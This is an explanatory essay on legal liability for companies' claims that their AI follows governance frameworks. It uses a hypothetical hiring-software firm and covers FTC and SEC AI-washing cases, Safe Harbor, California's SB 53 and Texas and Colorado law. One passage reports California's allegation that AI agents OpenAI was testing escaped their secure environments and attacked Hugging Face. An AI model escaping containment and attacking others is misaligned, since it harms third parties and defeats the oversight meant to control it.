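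However, the directive protects only consumers, and Pellworth sells to employers. The applicant in 140th place is a consumer in everyday life but hasn't bought anything from the company. Employers have to rely on rules about misleading advertising to businesses, national law and their contracts. In Germany, for example, a company that makes false claims about AI may be liable under unfair competition law and for misleading the other side in contract negotiations, according to *The fine print of AI hype* (2025) by the law firm Clyde & Co.

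### Testing Pellworth's sentence

Suppose Pellworth also sells job seekers a €15 report that estimates how its software would rank their applications, and advertises the report with the same sentence. The directive now applies, and each of the four claims must be assessed separately.

| "Aligned with ..." | Does the rule on broken codes apply? | What would make the claim risky |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | No, the principles are aspirational and Pellworth has not undertaken to be bound | Calling the software "OECD-approved" |
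| NIST framework | Probably not, since it suggests outcomes and companies don't sign up to it | Having no record of any comparison with the framework |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Doubtful, since its requirements are firm but "aligned with" is not a promise to be bound by them | Displaying a certification mark without a certificate |
| EU AI Act | No, because a code is by definition not imposed by law | Suggesting that the software already meets the high-risk requirements |

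The rule on broken codes therefore hardly applies to the sentence, though the general ban might. A job seeker could reasonably take "aligned with" to mean that someone at Pellworth had compared the software with the four texts. If the company could not produce that comparison when an authority asked for it, the authority could treat the claim as inaccurate. The authority would still have to show that the claim was likely to influence a purchase, which is uncertain for a €15 report whose buyers may never have heard of NIST.

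A 2024 amendment to Annex I, which applies from 27 September 2026, also bans companies from presenting a legal requirement for all products of a kind as a distinctive feature of their own offer. Once the high-risk rules apply to recruitment software, Pellworth couldn't use "complies with the EU AI Act" to suggest to consumers that it offers something extra.

### What American regulators have punished

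Under a 1983 policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who act reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent. It also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, so if Pellworth ran its first bias test after a complaint, it couldn't use the result to justify last year's advertisement.

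*Substantiate Your AI Claims Before They Become AI-Washing Challenges*, by the lawyers Lustigman and Greenbaum (2026), describes recent FTC cases against Workado and Cox Media Group. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, brought its first two AI-washing cases in March 2024. Clyde & Co report that the two investment advisers paid $400,000 in total. The table also lists an FTC case from December 2024 about face recognition.

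| Company and agency | Claim | What the agency alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, SEC | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | It did not have the AI capabilities it claimed | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions, SEC | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | $175,000 penalty |
| Workado, FTC | Its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate | Independent testing gave about 53% | No effectiveness claims without reliable evidence |
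| Cox Media Group and two marketing agencies, FTC | An algorithm listened to conversations near smart devices to target advertisements, with consumers' consent | The service did not listen, and consumers had not opted in | Nearly $1 million and limits on future claims |
| IntelliVision, FTC | Its face recognition had no racial or gender bias | It lacked evidence for the claim | No bias claims without reliable testing |

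The companies settled, so no court tested the allegations. The FTC also acts when the buyers are businesses, as in the Cox case, where advertisers paid for the listening service. An American employer that bought Pellworth's software could therefore complain to the FTC.

In June 2024 the SEC charged the founder of Joonko, a recruitment start-up that claimed to use AI to find job candidates from under-represented groups, with defrauding investors of at least $21 million. The SEC alleged that the founder lied about the company's customers and revenue as well as its technology. Securities law would also apply to Pellworth's sentence about the four frameworks if the company put it in a presentation to American investors.

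### Exaggerating AI and exaggerating its governance

Lawyers use "AI washing" mainly for exaggerated claims about whether a product uses AI or how well the AI works. Pellworth's sentence is about governance, meaning how the company controls its AI. No agency or researcher seems to have counted cases about such claims. None of the five settlements in the table concerned a claim to follow a governance framework, but two concerned governance if the term includes IntelliVision's claim about bias and Cox's claim about consent.

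Governance claims are harder to disprove than accuracy claims. An investigator can run a detector on 1,000 texts and compare the result with the advertised 98%, but there is no similar test for "aligned with the OECD AI Principles". It may also be hard to show that the claim mattered to buyers, though this would be easier when the buyers are employers, because some ask for such frameworks in their tenders.

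Several recent lawsuits concern what a company told the public about safety. Florida's Attorney General sued OpenAI in June 2026 under the state's law on deceptive practices. On 14 October, a group of other attorneys general sued the company for allegedly misleading users, including children, about its chatbot's safety.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI hosting platform Hugging Face in July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public it monitored such tests and ran them in secure environments. According to the complaint, the company broke its internal policies, missed signs that the agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

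These allegations cover what any case about false governance claims would need: a public assurance, conduct that contradicted it and an audience that was misled. California still has to prove them. It also accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, and could win on that claim even if a court found that the assurances had misled nobody. According to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026), OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem every major AI company has identified, and that it takes the problem seriously. This may be a fair point about nuisance, but it doesn't address the allegation that OpenAI's own assurances were misleading.

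### The FTC's inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI for possible violations of consumer protection law. The investigation began in the summer of 2026, and the agency later confirmed that it had issued subpoenas (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). News of the inquiry came on 30 September, one day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026).

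The FTC sent the subpoenas, each more than 50 pages long, on 14 October. It demanded documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). With these records, the FTC could compare what the companies told customers with what happened. On 26 October it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and people at other AI companies have received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

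The FTC has not publicly named any statement it considers deceptive. A subpoena is a way to gather evidence, so the inquiry doesn't yet show that either company misled anyone.

### Safe Harbor

Privacy law provides the closest precedent for large-scale self-declaration. From 2000, American companies could receive personal data from the EU if they joined a scheme called Safe Harbor. Each company certified to the US Department of Commerce that it followed seven privacy principles. It also published a privacy policy saying so and renewed its certification every year. The department kept a public list of certified companies, and the FTC could act against those that broke their commitments. Pellworth's sentence is not backed by a public list, a renewal requirement or a designated regulator.

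Connolly (2008), in *The US Safe Harbor*, checked every entry on the list for the consulting firm Galexia.

| Check | Entries remaining |
|---|---|
| On the list on 17 October 2008 | 1,597 |
| Not a duplicate or irrelevant, and membership current | 1,109 |
| Accessible privacy policy that mentions Safe Harbor | 925 |
| Policy names a body that handles disputes | 646 |
| All the basic checks passed | 348 |
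| Membership covers all kinds of personal data | 54 |

Only 31% of the current members passed the basic checks, which covered one of the seven principles. Some of the criteria were based on Connolly's own judgement. For example, 107 companies failed because their dispute service was too expensive for consumers, and without that criterion up to 455 could have passed. Connolly also examined companies' documents rather than how they handled data, so a company with a poor policy may have treated its customers' data well, or the reverse.

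On their websites, 206 organisations falsely claimed to be members of the scheme, and 112 of these claims were more than a year out of date. Private seal programmes, which were supposed to check companies, listed 36 of the 206 as current members. Another 24 organisations claimed that the Department of Commerce or the EU had certified them, although the scheme relied on self-certification.

In 2008, Connolly found no sign that the authorities had acted on any of this. The FTC brought its first cases the next year, against six companies that had let their certification lapse but still advertised it. They could have avoided the complaints by renewing or by correcting their policies, as the law firm Foley & Lardner explains in *FTC Obtains Consent Orders Against Companies Claiming to Be Safe Harbor Certified*. Twelve more companies, including National Football League teams, settled similar charges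 in January 2014, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *FTC Targets Multiple Industries in International Safe Harbor Enforcement Actions* (2014).

Most of these cases concerned expired membership, which an investigator can confirm by comparing a web page with a list. In 2011 and 2012 the FTC also brought cases against Google, Facebook and Myspace over how they treated users' data. In November 2014 it settled with TRUSTe, one of the seal programmes, for $200,000. TRUSTe had skipped its promised annual review more than 1,000 times.

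Enforcement helped somewhat. Galexia (2013) told the European Parliament that compliance had improved since its first report but that false claims were still common. In 2010, a company considering a false claim of membership could see that the FTC had pursued only six of the more than 200 companies that had made one.

The EU's Court of Justice ended the scheme on 6 October 2015 in *Schrems*, a case that began with Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems's complaint about Facebook. The Court declared the European Commission's approval of Safe Harbor invalid, mainly because the principles did not bind American public authorities and Europeans had no effective legal remedy against surveillance, rather than because of false membership claims.

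The judgment still contains a useful test for self-declarations. The Court accepted that self-certification can be lawful, but held that its reliability depends on effective ways to detect and punish breaches in practice. The EU and the United States kept self-certification in the schemes that replaced Safe Harbor in 2016 and 2023, but added more supervision and new remedies.

### California turns published promises into duties

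A California law known as SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies a similar idea to the most advanced AI models. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires developers of such models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. The law does not cover Pellworth, which is far too small and makes a different kind of software.

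The developer's framework has to describe its approach to ten subjects, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities, outside assessment, cybersecurity, and the use of national and international standards. If a developer writes in its framework that it will carry out a step from the NIST framework before each release, this voluntary step becomes a legal duty for that developer. But the law doesn't specify where developers must set their thresholds, and a weak framework is easier to comply with than a strong one.

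SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a developer's compliance with its own framework. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer may change its framework, but it must publish any material change within 30 days and explain the reasons.

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025) sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation and allows only the state's Attorney General to sue. According to the California Assembly, legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption while the bill was in progress. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of that revenue. A finding that the company had lied about safety might cost it more in lost customers.

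An early accusation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released a coding model without following its own safety framework (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and its framework requires special safeguards for some models in that class. The Midas Project can publicise a breach but can't sue over it under SB 53. The front page of California's November complaint cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws instead of SB 53, although unfair competition law also lets the state sue over breaches of other statutes.

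Companies can keep their most ambitious promises out of the framework they are legally bound to follow. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for the California law and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. That policy contained a promise to pause, which Anthropic later dropped. The duty to comply applies only to the framework published under the law. But the ban on false statements covers everything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, so the company still may not misdescribe its voluntary policy.

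### Following a framework as a defence

Texas instead uses voluntary frameworks to protect companies. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, bans a short list of practices, including building or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company has a defence if it discovered the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework for managing AI risks. It also has a defence if it found the violation through testing or outside feedback, even if it follows no framework.

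A company therefore cannot establish this defence just by saying that it follows NIST. Suppose Texas sued Pellworth because an engineer had deliberately made the software rank older applicants lower. Pellworth would need to show that its own review had uncovered this, and then produce the policies, risk assessments and test records that the framework describes. The sentence on its product page would prove neither. A court would also have to decide what "substantially complies" means for a framework that suggests outcomes but sets no requirements.

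Pellworth would rarely need the defence for an ordinary bias problem. Under the Texas law, unequal results alone don't prove intent to discriminate, so the low share of women on the company's shortlist would not by itself be a violation.

Colorado's AI Act, as legislators passed it in 2024, was broader. It required developers and users of high-risk systems, including hiring software, to take reasonable care against discrimination, intentional or not. A company had a defence if it could prove that it had found and corrected a violation and otherwise complied with the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent.

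Colorado's legislators postponed the act's start from February to 30 June 2026 to give themselves time to revise it. A company that wants to rely on the 2024 defence therefore has to check whether the current text still contains it.

Such defences give companies a reason to do the work behind a declaration and keep records of it, since a vague claim won't help a defendant who carries the burden of proof. But a company may produce impressive records without changing its software, and something similar happened with some environmental management systems. Colorado's 2024 text partly guarded against this by also requiring the company to correct the violation.

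### Does liability reward vagueness?

A company is most exposed to enforcement when its promise is precise. Aspirational commitments fall outside the EU's rule on broken codes, and under SB 53 a developer can be penalised for breaking its own framework but not for writing an unambitious one. Connolly pointed out a similar weakness in Safe Harbor: the FTC could compare a company's conduct only with its published promises, so a company that published none might escape enforcement.

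Suppose Pellworth considers replacing its sentence with "We test every version against the four-fifths rule and withdraw any that fails." The company is honest, but there is a 5% chance each year that a rushed release breaks the promise, at a cost of €200,000 in penalties, refunds and legal fees. The expected cost is €10,000 a year. If the vague sentence carries a 1% chance of a €100,000 loss, it costs €1,000. The precise promise is therefore worth making only if it brings in at least €9,000 more:

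0.05 × €200,000 − 0.01 × €100,000 = €9,000

If employers treat the two sentences alike, the precise one brings in nothing extra, and Pellworth's lawyers will sensibly recommend the vague one.

Regulators may not be able to count on customers to punish every kind of exaggeration. In *AI-washing*, Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025) asked 401 Americans to read about an invented health insurer that claimed either to use AI or not to, and then revealed the truth. People who learned that the insurer had falsely claimed to use AI judged it no more harshly than people who learned that its claim was true. People who learned that it had hidden its use of AI did judge it more harshly. The experiment only tested claims about whether the insurer used AI, and people might react more strongly to a company that lied about testing for discrimination.

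The law can reduce the advantage of vague claims in several ways. Authorities can judge the overall impression, treating four official-looking logos beside the word "aligned" as a claim of approval. They can demand evidence even for loosely worded factual claims. The good-faith exemption in SB 53 lowers the risk for a developer whose precise statement turns out to be wrong, though a careless developer can also try to rely on it. Legislators can also rule out vagueness by prescribing what a company must declare, as the EU AI Act does for providers of high-risk systems.

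Liability also makes a precise promise more believable. Suppose an employer offers a contract worth €50,000 in profit if the seller accepts the promise about the four-fifths rule as a contract term. Pellworth has a 5% risk of breaking the promise, which gives an expected cost of €10,000, so it would sign. A seller that never tests its software might have a 60% risk and an expected cost of €120,000, so it would do better to refuse.
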